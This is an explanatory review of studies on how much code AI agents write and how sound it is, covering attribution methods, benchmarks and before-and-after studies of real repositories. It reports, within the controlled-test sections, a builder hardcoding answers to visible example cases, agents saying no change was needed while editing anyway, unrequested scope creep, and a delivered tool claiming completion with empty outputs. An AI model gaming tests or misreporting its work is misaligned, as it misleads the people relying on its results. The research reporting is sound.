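Some researchers judge whether an agent was involved in a pull request by the name of its branch, the separate copy of the code in which somebody prepares a change. Codex starts its branch names with "codex/". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports other evidence of the agent's involvement for 95% of branches with that prefix and 98% of those starting "copilot/", but only 49% for "cursor/" and 42% for "claude/". The unconfirmed branches could come from people who copied the naming habit or from agents that left no signature.

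Configuration files can help identify some projects whose commits have no marks. An agent may read its instructions from a file such as `CLAUDE.md`, which developers often commit so that colleagues can share it. But the file's presence doesn't show that anybody used the agent. Khosravani and Mockus found 21,078 projects with Claude files, and 63.6% of them also had commits with Claude's marks. The true rate of use is higher, because that figure leaves out unsigned work. A search for these files also misses some projects, since Robbes and colleagues estimate that 20% of projects with agent files keep all of them out of the shared repository. The files can help to find candidates, as in the first step of VibeApps, but they can't show whether the agent wrote 5% or 95% of the code.

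Session logs are much more precise. Entire takes snapshots while the agent works and compares them with what the developer finally commits, so it can attribute each line. Baumann and colleagues also replayed every edit in order and tagged each line as the agent's or as already there, to see how much of the agent's work the developer kept. This too has gaps:

- If a developer and an agent edit a file at the same time, the log may not match the file.
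- If a developer rewrites an agent's line, it becomes a human line, however small the change.
- A function that the developer pastes in from a chatbot in another window presumably counts as human too.
- If a developer discards everything the agent wrote, there is no commit and the session never enters the data.

Logs also exist only for people who agree to record themselves. Baumann and colleagues describe these people as early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

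Other researchers rely on developers' code comments that mention AI. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matched each comment to the function or file it referred to, and collected 42,792 smaller units, mostly functions, and 9,843 whole files that were probably generated. For comparison, it used code of similar size, in the same language, from before the repository's first sign of AI. This is one of the more careful comparison groups available, but few developers write such comments, and those who do may be unusually conscientious.

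When there is no trace, we can only guess from style. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to do this for Python functions. They started with about 4,000 human-written functions, mostly from 2018, before capable models existed. One model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description, producing pairs that did the same job. Given a human-written and a generated function it hadn't seen, the classifier scored the generated one higher about 96% of the time.

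A classifier with known error rates can give a good estimate for a large group even though it misjudges many individual functions. Daniotti and colleagues correct for the errors with this formula:

*estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)*

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the classifier flags 90% of generated functions and 10% of human ones, and that it flags 34% of the functions in some sample. The estimated share of generated functions is (34 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 30%. But a person wrote about one in five of the flagged functions, so the classifier would be a poor way to decide whether one small project passes a 90% test.

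With the real error rates, Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that US developers contributed to GitHub at the end of 2024. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, and the classifier is probably out of date too, because they trained it on the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. If newer models write in a different style and the detection rate in the example falls to 60%, the classifier will flag 25% of the same sample. Anyone using the old error rates would then estimate that AI wrote 19% of the sample, when the true share is 30%.

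### Agents in new projects, and what companies count

By early 2026, most new GitHub projects of at least modest size showed signs of a coding agent. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,794 projects that began after 29 August 2025 and had at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten stars. It found that 71.8% to 76.2% of them used agents, compared with 26.5% to 32.9% of 127,670 older projects. The lower figure in each range counts projects with visible traces of an agent, and the higher one adds an estimate for people whose commits have no such marks. An earlier count in *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, 2026) found 22% to 29% among 128,018 projects.

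The selection criteria probably inflate the figure for new projects. These projects had only about seven months to accumulate 100 commits, which is easier with an agent, and many of them are tools for AI agents. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the commit requirement and say that a study with different thresholds might reach a different conclusion.

But Robbes and colleagues think they missed many agent-written commits. The median commit that looked human added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. They suggest that many of these commits are unsigned agent work, and it's hard to believe that people suddenly tripled the size of their commits.

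A project can count as having adopted an agent because of a single configuration file, so adoption doesn't show that it meets a 90% rule. In the new projects, the median share of commits with an agent's mark is close to 30%, against about 10% in the older ones. The upper quartile is around 75%, so most new projects would fail the commit half of the VibeApps test, at least on the visible evidence. The number of projects rises again above 80%, so there may be a second peak here too.

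Khosravani and Mockus get far lower figures from a collection with many more small and obscure projects. Among projects with at least one marked commit, agents made 6.7% of commits, excluding those by conventional bots, in March 2026, up from 1.6% in December 2025. Both results can be right, because an average over hundreds of thousands of repositories includes many where somebody tried an agent once, while Robbes and colleagues selected for active projects.

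Companies quote much higher shares, but these measure something else. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Claude generates more than 80% of the new production code that Anthropic merges, according to Ghosh's *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (2026).

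Both percentages refer to new code. If a company with 100 million lines of code adds 10 million in a year and a model writes 75% of the new lines, the model has written about 7% of the total (these numbers are also invented). Because Google's engineers approve the code, the company's 75% is evidence of agentic engineering, or at least of AI-assisted programming, rather than of vibe coding in the strict sense. The percentage doesn't measure how carefully the engineers read the code before approving it or how much of it they change.

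Survey figures are even looser. EconoTimes contrasts Google's number with a Sonar survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That 42% could include a function that a programmer wrote after a long discussion with a chatbot, which a count of model-produced lines would exclude.

### One project under each test

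In a hypothetical project with 10,000 lines in 100 commits, an agent wrote 9,300 lines in 60 commits, including the first. A person wrote the other 700 lines in 40 commits.

| Test | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of lines | 9,300 of 10,000 is 93% | Passes |
| At least 90% of commits | 60 of 100 is 60% | Fails |
| At least 99% of lines | 93% | Fails |
| The maker calls it vibe-coded | Depends on what the maker wrote | Unknown |
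| Nobody reviewed the code | No record either way | Undecided |

VibeApps would leave this project out, because Deng and colleagues require 90% on both counts. The project fails on commits largely because the person commits often, about 18 lines at a time, while the agent's commits average 155 lines. If the person had combined those 40 small commits into five, the agent's share would be 60 of 65, or 92%, and the project would pass with the same code.

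The project as a whole fails the 99% test, but Baumann and colleagues apply the test to individual sessions. If the person made the 40 small commits separately, without the agent, every session behind the agent's 60 commits could still count as vibe coding.

The review test is undecided because several histories fit these numbers. A shop owner might have changed colours and wording by hand for a month without ever opening the files that handle payments. An engineer might have read every diff and made 40 small corrections to the agent's logic. Or the agent might have written all 10,000 lines, with the developer turning off the co-author line after the 60th commit. The authorship figures are the same in all three cases, but only the engineer's project falls outside the strict definition.

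### Share as a stand-in for review

SWE-chat provides the strongest evidence that users may still read code written mostly by a model. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify user behavior in each session. "Expert nitpickers" keep a stable goal and meticulously correct the agent's output, "vague requesters" leave most decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" switch goals partway through. Nitpickers were the most common type, both overall and in the vibe-coding sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines. In the 36.7% of vibe-coding sessions with a nitpicker, the user seems to have been paying close attention.

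The 36.7% is only approximate. When two people labelled the same 90 sessions, they agreed on 79% of them, or 0.66 after allowing for chance. The language model matched the final human labels on 69% of 100 sessions, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking such labels at face value. A user could also correct the model precisely without reading the code, for example by describing exactly how a menu should behave and rejecting four attempts without looking at a diff.

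They also report that users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts in every mode, including vibe coding. This is weaker evidence that users reviewed the code than it looks, because they count reports that something doesn't work as pushback. Karpathy, who had stopped reading the code, would probably count as pushing back when he pasted in an error message without comment.

In vibe-coding sessions, 65.0% of all the lines the agent wrote survived into the commit, compared with 55.9% in collaborative sessions. Baumann and colleagues say they can't tell whether users accepted more because they checked less or because the agent did better work.

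The share of code a model wrote will probably become a worse indicator of how careful a developer is. Sessions that count as vibe coding under the 99% rule grew from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. It seems more likely that agents improved until people rarely needed to type a line themselves than that so many developers stopped caring within eight months. If so, careful and careless developers will increasingly both be at 99%, and the cut-off will no longer separate them.

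Researchers who use authorship can reasonably reply that review mostly leaves no trace in a commit, as Robbes and colleagues point out. Despite the errors above, researchers can count authorship by the same rules across thousands of repositories, and other people can check the counts. They can't calculate a defect rate using a definition that nobody can apply to a dataset. The model-written share also gives some information about review, since a project with a 95% share is surely more likely to contain unread code than one with 10%.

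Deng and colleagues reasonably conclude that the VibeApps projects were unlikely to have been reviewed before release, because they were built so quickly. A project of median length and duration would have grown by almost 1,000 lines a day. Someone could read that much, but few people would do so carefully for eight days in a row. The speed makes Deng and colleagues' rule a better guide to unreviewed code than the 90% figure alone, particularly for projects released within a day or two.

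Review can also be partly measured. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses code, task list and calendar records from 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Similar records exist for public projects that use pull requests, and a researcher could combine them with the authorship share to separate generated code that somebody discussed from generated code that was merged without discussion. Approving a change without reading it would still look like review, but the comments and revisions would be harder to fake.

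This wouldn't help with people who work alone, such as the café owner with the booking app.

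## Controlled tests: excess code, unrequested changes and weak structure

In most of the controlled tests below, nobody reviewed the code before the researchers measured it, so these tests are closer to strict vibe coding than most studies of real projects are. The main exception is a trial with human developers, who used AI assistants in late 2024 much as they would at work. The other experiments tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of which have since been replaced by newer ones.

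### Patches longer than the human fix

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, each with tests and a human-written patch that fixes it. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared these patches with those from models on the benchmark's main leaderboard. They looked only at patches that solved the task, and they removed new files, changes to tests and anything that wasn't Python. They then divided the length of the agent's patch, in characters, by the length of the human one, and counted the agent's patch as bloated if the ratio was above 1.5.

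Every model wrote bloated patches for more than 15% of the tasks it solved. Models that solved more tasks didn't write noticeably more concise code. More recent models wrote longer patches on average and had a larger share of patches above 1.5.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents, because their patches are first drafts, while the human patches are the versions that projects accepted, usually after review. A developer's first draft would probably be longer than the accepted version. But discarding new files also hides some of the agents' bloat, because extra code that an agent puts in a new module isn't counted.

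Wang, Yang and colleagues then asked two models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, why the longer patches were longer. They gave each model the issue and both patches and let it choose several causes from a list of five.

| Cause | Example | Share of the longer patches |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose code | A hand-written loop where a built-in function would do | About 60% |
| Scope creep | Reformatting code that has nothing to do with the issue | 50–65% |
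| Excess defensive code | A check for a missing value that the human author trusted not to occur | 20–30% |
| Excess comments and documentation | A comment that explains an obvious line | 20–30% |
| Over-engineering | A new class or setting that the fix doesn't need | About 10% |

The length measurements are reliable, but the shares assigned to each cause are rough. Both judges had to assume that the human patch was minimal and optimal and to name at least one cause, so neither could answer that an extra check was worth having. The paper reports no comparison with human readers, and agreement between two models following the same instructions is weak support for the shares.

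The scope creep category is also broad. It includes changes to imports and to any function that the human patch left alone, so a reasonable fix in a different place could count. In a separate comparison of what the patches do, the judges found behaviour changes unrelated to the issue in only a little over 10% of all solved tasks. That figure and the scope creep figure have different denominators, but they suggest that much of the scope creep is reformatting and rearrangement, which takes reviewers time but doesn't change what the program does. The longer patches weren't more complete either, since around 20% of all the solutions lacked something that the human patch did.

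### Refactoring that doesn't stop

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ever decline to edit code. They asked agents ten times in a row to refactor a program, which means to restructure it without changing what it does. Unlike a bug fix, refactoring has no obvious end. Another model played the developer and was instructed never to say what to change or why. The programs needed little work. They were 50 reference solutions to textbook algorithm problems, each 13 to 229 lines long, and ten top-graded student projects in Java.

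A sensible agent would decline to change the code at the first request, or tidy it once and then stop. SonarQube's measurements support this, since complexity, warnings and estimated technical debt fell sharply after the first request and then levelled off, while the number of links between classes kept rising. But across five models and 3,000 requests, the agents left the code unchanged only 454 times.

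Jiang and colleagues measured churn, the total of lines added, deleted and edited, divided by the original size. On the algorithm problems, churn before the first request that produced no edit was:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 8.2 times the original code
- Claude Opus 4.8: 9.4 times
- GPT-5.5: 9.5 times
- GPT-5.4-mini: 20.5 times
- GPT-5.4: 31.0 times

A line that an agent rewrites three times counts three times, so these numbers don't mean that the files grew eightfold. On the student projects, churn was only 0.47 to 0.88 times the original size. But those projects had 1,395 to 2,065 lines, so the agents still changed at least about 650 lines of code that was already good.

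On the algorithm problems, Opus 4.8 was the quickest to leave the code unchanged, on about the third request. But as the requests continued, it changed lines amounting to another 6.7 times the original code, the most of any model. All five models also added far more functions and classes than they removed.

Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited the code in the same turn in which they said no change was needed. For Opus 4.8 on the student projects, this happened in 71.7% of the turns with such a statement. This figure is doubtful because the team found the statements with a keyword search, and when checking the search, they counted every flagged turn in which the agent edited code as a search error. Such turns made up 28% of flagged turns overall. The team's measure of self-contradiction counts the same turns, so it can't distinguish a real contradiction from a keyword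 match on an innocent phrase.

The result held when the team varied the set-up. A simulated expert who gave concrete directions got more churn before the first stop. On large open-source projects, a single request could change thousands of lines, though these were a small part of each project. The team used a model to play the developer because some agents recognised that they were in a test when the request was just the word "refactor".

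The team describes this developer as deliberately demanding, and few people would ask ten times without giving a reason. The developer also asked for the edits, so they weren't scope creep. The experiment is most relevant to vibe coders in the strict sense, who can't judge code and rely on the agent to say when it is good enough, and none of the five models did this reliably.

### Programs that agents keep extending

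Most programs change because people want new features, so *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 problems whose requirements grow over three to eight steps. In one, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later steps add two more languages, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally three further languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it later. At each step the agent receives the new specification and its files from the previous step, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

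The benchmark has two measures of quality, which don't depend on whether the program works. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the degree to which complexity piles up in a few functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of places where the code branches or loops:

*mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)*

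*erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions*

The login check shown earlier has seven lines, one loop and three conditions, so its complexity is 5 and its mass is 5 × √7, or about 13. If the only other function in the program has 100 lines and a complexity of 12, its mass is 120, and erosion is 120 out of 133, or 90%.

The test covered fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5. None finished a whole problem with every test passing. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of the 196 steps. This standard is harsh because the tests for each step include those from earlier steps. Counting only the tests of functions that the specification spells out, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 66.8% of steps.

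Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average complexity of the worst function rose from 27.5 at the first step to 69.0 at the last. In one run, the main function that Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. It repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options, where one small helper function would have been enough. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from such duplication.

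Newer models weren't consistently better. Average erosion fell from 0.64 for GPT-5.3 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5 but rose from 0.70 for Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, while the repositories averaged 0.34 and 0.19. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as per commit in the repositories.

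The comparison of speeds means little, because a step adds a whole feature while a commit may only fix a typo. The comparison of levels is better but has two problems. The agents' programs are small, so a single long function can dominate the erosion score, as in the example above. The verbosity patterns also come partly from wasteful code that people had seen agents write, so they may miss the kinds of wordy code that people write.

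The most useful part of the study is probably a test in which three models repeated the benchmark with a prompt that listed wordy and over-engineered habits to avoid.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Steps with all tests passed | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | Avoid sloppy code | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
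| | Avoid sloppy code | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| | Avoid sloppy code | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |

Instructing agents to attend to code quality cut erosion by between a third and a little over a half. With that instruction, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human repository and only slightly more verbose. The finding that agents write code twice as eroded as people's therefore applies to agents that were not given the instruction, and many vibe coders presumably don't give it.

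With the instruction, code started out cleaner but mostly still got worse at about the same rate as before, and only GPT-5.4 ended with better code than it started with. The instruction may also have made some of the code less correct. GPT-5.5 fully passed 18 steps, down from 29, which could be chance in a single run or could mean that some of the "slop" was handling cases that the tests checked.

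### Whether the next change is harder

Complexity and duplication matter mainly because they are supposed to make later work harder. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested that directly with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. For each task they followed the same steps:

1. They deleted the bodies of the functions that the original human patch had changed, leaving only their names and inputs.
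2. An agent filled the functions in again. The team kept its version only if it passed the existing tests and hadn't already solved the original issue.
3. The agent then had to solve the original issue twice, once starting from its own version of the functions and once from the human version.

The team tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent solved fewer issues when it started from agent code than from human code. The largest gap was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, where it solved 45.2% from human code and 32.0% from its own. Many of the other gaps were between 3 and 8 percentage points. Claude did better with agent code on the smallest benchmark, but only 16 tasks in that benchmark were usable for all four models.

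Each run happened only once, so some outcomes would have differed by chance. Among the 454 pairs with different outcomes, the human version led to success in 64.3%. If authorship made no difference, that share would be about half.

When the agent's version handled bad input or errors differently from the human's, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. For example, the human function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's quietly returns a default. Both pass the existing tests, but later code may depend on the error. Such a change was the clearest sign in the inherited code of which version would lead to success. The code's length and complexity did not predict this. The result is a reason to care about the excess defensive code in the longer patches, although a model judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined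 to such a change.

The design may overstate the gap. The tests for the follow-on issue come from a project that contained the human version, so they may depend on some of its conventions. The human code may also have been in the models' training data, since the repositories are public.

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compares agents working on cleaner and messier versions of the same code. Across six pairs and 33 tasks, cleaner code didn't change whether the agent finished, but it did reduce the agent's footprint. Together with Patel and colleagues' result, this suggests that ordinary untidiness matters less to an agent's success than hidden differences between how the code behaves and the behavior the next change relies on.

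### Whether people find it harder

The findings above concern coding agents, but Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) studied human developers in *Echoes of AI*. They describe their study as the first randomised trial aimed at the maintainability of code from AI-assisted developers. The trial took place in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional programmers.

In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, about half with an AI assistant and half without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase, without any AI. If the AI-assisted solutions were harder to understand, the developers extending them should have taken longer or produced worse code.

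Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in completion time or in the quality of the final code, and estimated that any benefit from AI use was small and highly uncertain. One strength of the study is that it randomly assigned the code each participant received. Another is that it directly measured the work of the next person to handle the code, which is the outcome that matters.

The trial does have limits:

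- Two thirds of the people assigned to the second phase never submitted a valid solution. With 75 who did, the trial would probably have missed a modest difference.
- Some participants found the task too simple, so the code may not have been complicated enough for poor design to matter.
- Participants in the first phase mostly worked in the way they preferred, so the AI users may have differed from the others in ways that the analysis couldn't fully correct for.
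- The score for code quality is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works, although the team registered its design in advance.

The study's main limitation for this question is the tools participants used, mostly GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. The researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an agent, so the trial tested professionals programming with AI assistance. It is decent evidence that such assistance doesn't by itself make code harder for colleagues to work with, but it provides little evidence about code that nobody read.

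Length can also mislead. In the first phase, four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The longest solution had 10,788 new lines, but about 90% of them were comments, tests and a styling library, and it had the second-highest quality score in the phase.

Patel and colleagues considered having people extend code written by agents but decided against it because they would have had to recruit many developers. Larger trials have mostly measured speed. Borg and colleagues cite experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, in which access to Copilot led to 26% more completed tasks per week. The only measure of quality in those experiments was whether the software still built successfully.

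### Software that reads as complete

The experiments so far mostly measure code that works. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether software that looks finished does its job. Its 25 tasks all involve AI agents, meaning programs that use a model to do one recurring job, such as translating scientific PDFs. Ten are to build a new agent, ten are to add features to an existing one, and five are to improve a score on a given measure.

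The builder receives written requirements and a few examples (two for new agents and new features). The team then freezes what the builder delivers and runs it on other cases that the requirements cover, and a model grades the results. This resembles a customer who describes what they want, tries the product on a couple of examples and then starts using it.

The builders were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two DeepSeek-V4 models and Qwen3.6. The best of them averaged 19.1 out of 100 for new agents and 31.6 for added features. Eleven of the new agents scored at least 90 on the examples the builder could see but averaged 9.9 on those it could not.

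In 58.1% of 270 runs, the delivered agent didn't produce a valid result, nearly always because it stopped with an error or ran out of time. The team also had a model review the source code of every delivery. Excluding Qwen3.6, which did worst on both counts, deliveries that later scored zero averaged 44.2 for code quality, and those that scored above zero averaged 45.8. The model's review was therefore almost useless for telling working software from software that did nothing, which is a reason to distrust model judges that never run the code they rate.

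Silent failures are worse than crashes for a customer who doesn't read code, because they would notice a crash the first time they ran the program. In 28 of the 33 deliveries that added features to an existing agent, some of the new features were missing, incomplete or never called by the rest of the program. One documentation tool ran without errors and reported that it had finished, but left four of its five required kinds of output empty every time.

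These results may not carry over to ordinary software. The tasks were modelled on mature open-source projects and current products, which are much harder to build than a booking app for a café. The study had no human builders, so it can't show whether a person given the same two examples and the same time would do better. Scores also varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on three attempts at one task under identical conditions, and the main comparison tried each task only once. The gap between the visible examples and the rest is more trustworthy than any single score because it was wide and recurred under other conditions. Builders given two and a half times as long for each case still scored 70.3 on the visible examples and 31.5 on the others.

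### Proposed causes

Researchers often blame training that rewards passing tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that the field has optimised agents for completing tasks alone, and Jiang and colleagues point out that coding benchmarks reward a correct change but never the decision to leave code alone. The explanation is plausible because a missing check can make a test fail while an unnecessary one rarely does, so a model that learns from test results should drift toward more checks and more code. The rising length of patches and the weak link between length and success both fit this explanation.

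But none of these experiments involved training a model, so none tests it. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides how much their training relied on tests. A proper test would train two copies of one model, one with a penalty for unnecessary code, and compare the code they write.

The instruction to avoid sloppy code also tests whether models write this way because they can't do better. They can largely avoid excess code, since the same models wrote much tidier code when asked. They may be unable to avoid the decline over successive steps, because the instruction had little effect on it.

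AgentSWE comes closer to showing the effect of visible tests, though it studies models at work, not in training. One builder wrote the answers to its two example cases directly into the program. But in an experiment on two of the commissions, giving two examples instead of none raised the score by about 30 points on each, which suggests that visible examples don't mainly encourage this sort of cheating. Two more examples did nothing for one task and lowered the score on the other, but with three attempts per condition that could be noise. Telling the builder to write extra cases and test the program on them made no clear difference.

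Jiang and colleagues attribute endless refactoring to models' eagerness to please. Earlier research found that chatbots agree with users' opinions and abandon correct answers under pressure, and traced this partly to training on human ratings, which can reward answers people like over correct ones. Jiang and colleagues cite that research but don't test whether the same tendency causes endless refactoring.

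They do test whether the habit depends on the wording of the request, the size of the code or how long the model reasons, and it persisted when each of these changed. The reasoning test is narrow because it used GPT-5.5 on a single binary-search program. A simpler explanation is that the agent refactors because it was told to, and the tests don't rule this out. To tell whether an agent is following the instruction or seeking approval, researchers would need to vary what the user seems to want while keeping the instruction the same.

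The third explanation is lost context. An agent that starts a new session has the code but not the reasons behind it, so it may duplicate existing code or patch around a design whose purpose isn't clear from the code. Every step in SlopCodeBench starts a new session. Orlanski and colleagues didn't run the same problems with the conversation kept, so their results can't show how much of the decline comes from lost context.

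Other experiments suggest it isn't the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues' agents kept the full conversation through all ten requests and still undid their own work. GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 functions or classes per algorithm problem after adding them a few requests earlier. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, the agent that solved the follow-on issue had only the code to work from in both conditions, and it still did worse with the agent-written version.

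## Real projects before and after they adopt AI tools

Public repositories show what happens to generated code over months in projects that people use and keep changing. In most of the projects below, somebody could have reviewed the code before it was merged, so the results are weaker evidence about vibe coding in the strict sense. The results also seem to conflict. Projects that adopt AI tools accumulate more static-analysis warnings and more complex code than similar projects, but when researchers compare individual pull requests, agents' changes look about as sound as people's.

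### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences is the formal version of a before-and-after comparison that also follows similar projects. It assumes that, without the tool, the adopters would have changed in the same proportion as the others. Four invented numbers, for the average count of warnings per project, show the calculation:

| | Before adoption | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
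| Projects that adopted the tool | 200 | 312 |
| Similar projects that didn't | 150 | 180 |

Warnings in the comparison group grew by 20%. With the same growth, the adopters would have 240 warnings. They have 312, which is 30% more, and that 30% is the method's estimate of the tool's effect. A plain before-and-after comparison would have given an estimate of 56%.

The answer depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed in the same way without the tool. Researchers can't check that directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends in the months before adoption. Even if they did, the assumption fails when something else happens to the adopters at the same time. For example, a team might adopt an AI tool because it is about to start a large rewrite.

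### Cursor: a short speed-up and a lasting rise in complexity

He and colleagues used this method on 806 repositories that added a configuration file for Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, taking the file's date as the date of adoption. Each repository had at least ten stars, and the medians were 51 stars and three contributors.

To build the comparison group, they estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on its age and past activity, such as pull requests, issues and active users. They then matched each adopter with up to three projects that never adopted Cursor but were about as likely to, and that used the same main language. This gave them 1,380 comparison projects. They measured all the projects monthly from January 2024 to August 2025.

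In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits, but these gains were gone after two months. Warnings rose by 30.3% and cognitive complexity by 41.6%, and these increases lasted. The share of duplicated lines showed no clear change. The warning count is SonarQube's total for reliability, maintainability and security, so the added warnings could be mostly trivial or partly serious.

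Projects that adopted Cursor seem to have gained warnings mainly because they gained code, though the code also seems somewhat more complex than its length would predict. He et al. fitted a second model that tracks how code size, warnings, complexity and development speed affect each other from month to month. In that model, growth in code size accounted for most of the rise in warnings, and Cursor itself had no measurable additional effect. Complexity still rose 9% after the model accounted for code size. (The paper's discussion gives 25%, but the published coefficient corresponds to 9%.) The first model also controlled for lines of code and still estimated a 30% rise in warnings, so how much of the rise comes from more code rather than worse code depends on the model.

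The second model also linked higher complexity and more warnings to slower work the next month, the expected effect of technical debt. But debt can't be the main reason the speed gain vanished, because by the model's estimates, complexity would have had to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel it. He and colleagues think it more likely that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, got frustrated and used it less. The speed gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration.

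The study therefore measures the effect of adopting Cursor, whether or not people kept using it. This probably understates the quality effects for heavy users. Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor was the cause.

### Agents that open their own pull requests

Cursor works inside a programmer's editor. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied nearly the same method to agents that work alone and submit pull requests, such as OpenAI's Codex and Devin. They dated adoption from a project's first agent pull request and required at least ten such requests. Most projects adopted agents between April and July 2025, and the data run to November 2025.

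The adopters are grouped by whether they had already used an AI code editor such as Cursor. An asterisk marks changes that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Average change after adoption | No earlier AI editor (401 projects, 606 for comparison) | Earlier AI editor (117 projects, 73 for comparison) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36.3%* | +3.1% |
| Lines added | +76.6%* | −6.3% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +17.7%* | +19.0% |
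| Cognitive complexity | +34.9%* | +42.9%* |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.9% | −0.9% |

The paper's headline figures, about 18% more warnings and 39% more complexity, fall between those for projects new to AI tools and those for projects that already had an AI editor. In the first group, the speed gain was still there after six months, unlike with Cursor, while the increase in complexity grew from about 21% in the month of adoption to about 49% five months later. The second group's code also became more complex, but these projects did not speed up, and by the sixth month they were making roughly 35% fewer commits than expected.

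In the smaller group, however, complexity was already significantly above the expected level two months before an agent's first pull request. The agent can't have caused that, but the AI editor could have, or a burst of development that also led the team to try an agent. Agarwal and colleagues call such early gaps isolated but concerning. The figures for the 401 projects are better evidence because both that group and its comparison group are larger.

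### What AI-authored commits add, remove and leave behind

A project's totals can't show which changes made the code worse. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu and colleagues applied their before-and-after check to 302,579 commits with an AI tool's mark, from 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. The study covered GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin, and code in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

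The commits introduced 484,366 new issues, but about 91% of commits introduced none, and the rest averaged about 17 each. Code smells, meaning habits that make code harder to understand or change, made up 89.3% of the issues, while 6.0% were probable errors and 4.7% were security problems. The most common issue was code that catches every error, often without reporting it, much like some of the excess defensive code in the controlled tests. For example, Claude Code wrote code in ArchiveBox, a web-archiving tool, that silently ignored any failure to read a data file. Somebody fixed it within hours. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin passed on a variable that didn't exist, which made the function crash, and the error went unfixed for 42 days.

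Two people checked 99 of the issues by hand and judged 86% to be real, compared with 18% in the earlier check of SonarQube's warnings. The two checks involved different tools and standards, though, and a real issue can be as minor as an unused argument.

The same commits also removed 439,817 code smells, 7,069 more than they introduced. But they introduced about 1.5 security problems for each one they removed, and they added more probable errors than they fixed. This is consistent with a tool that tidies code well but doesn't always account for how a program will be used.

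Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its repository. Of the 464,900 they could track, 22.7% were still there. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. It looks as if issues either disappear quickly or stay, although the older and newer ones come from different periods and different mixes of tools. An issue counts as gone even if somebody deleted or rewrote the file, so those that disappeared were not necessarily fixed. The team also collected commits from all branches, so some of the missing issues may never have reached the main version.

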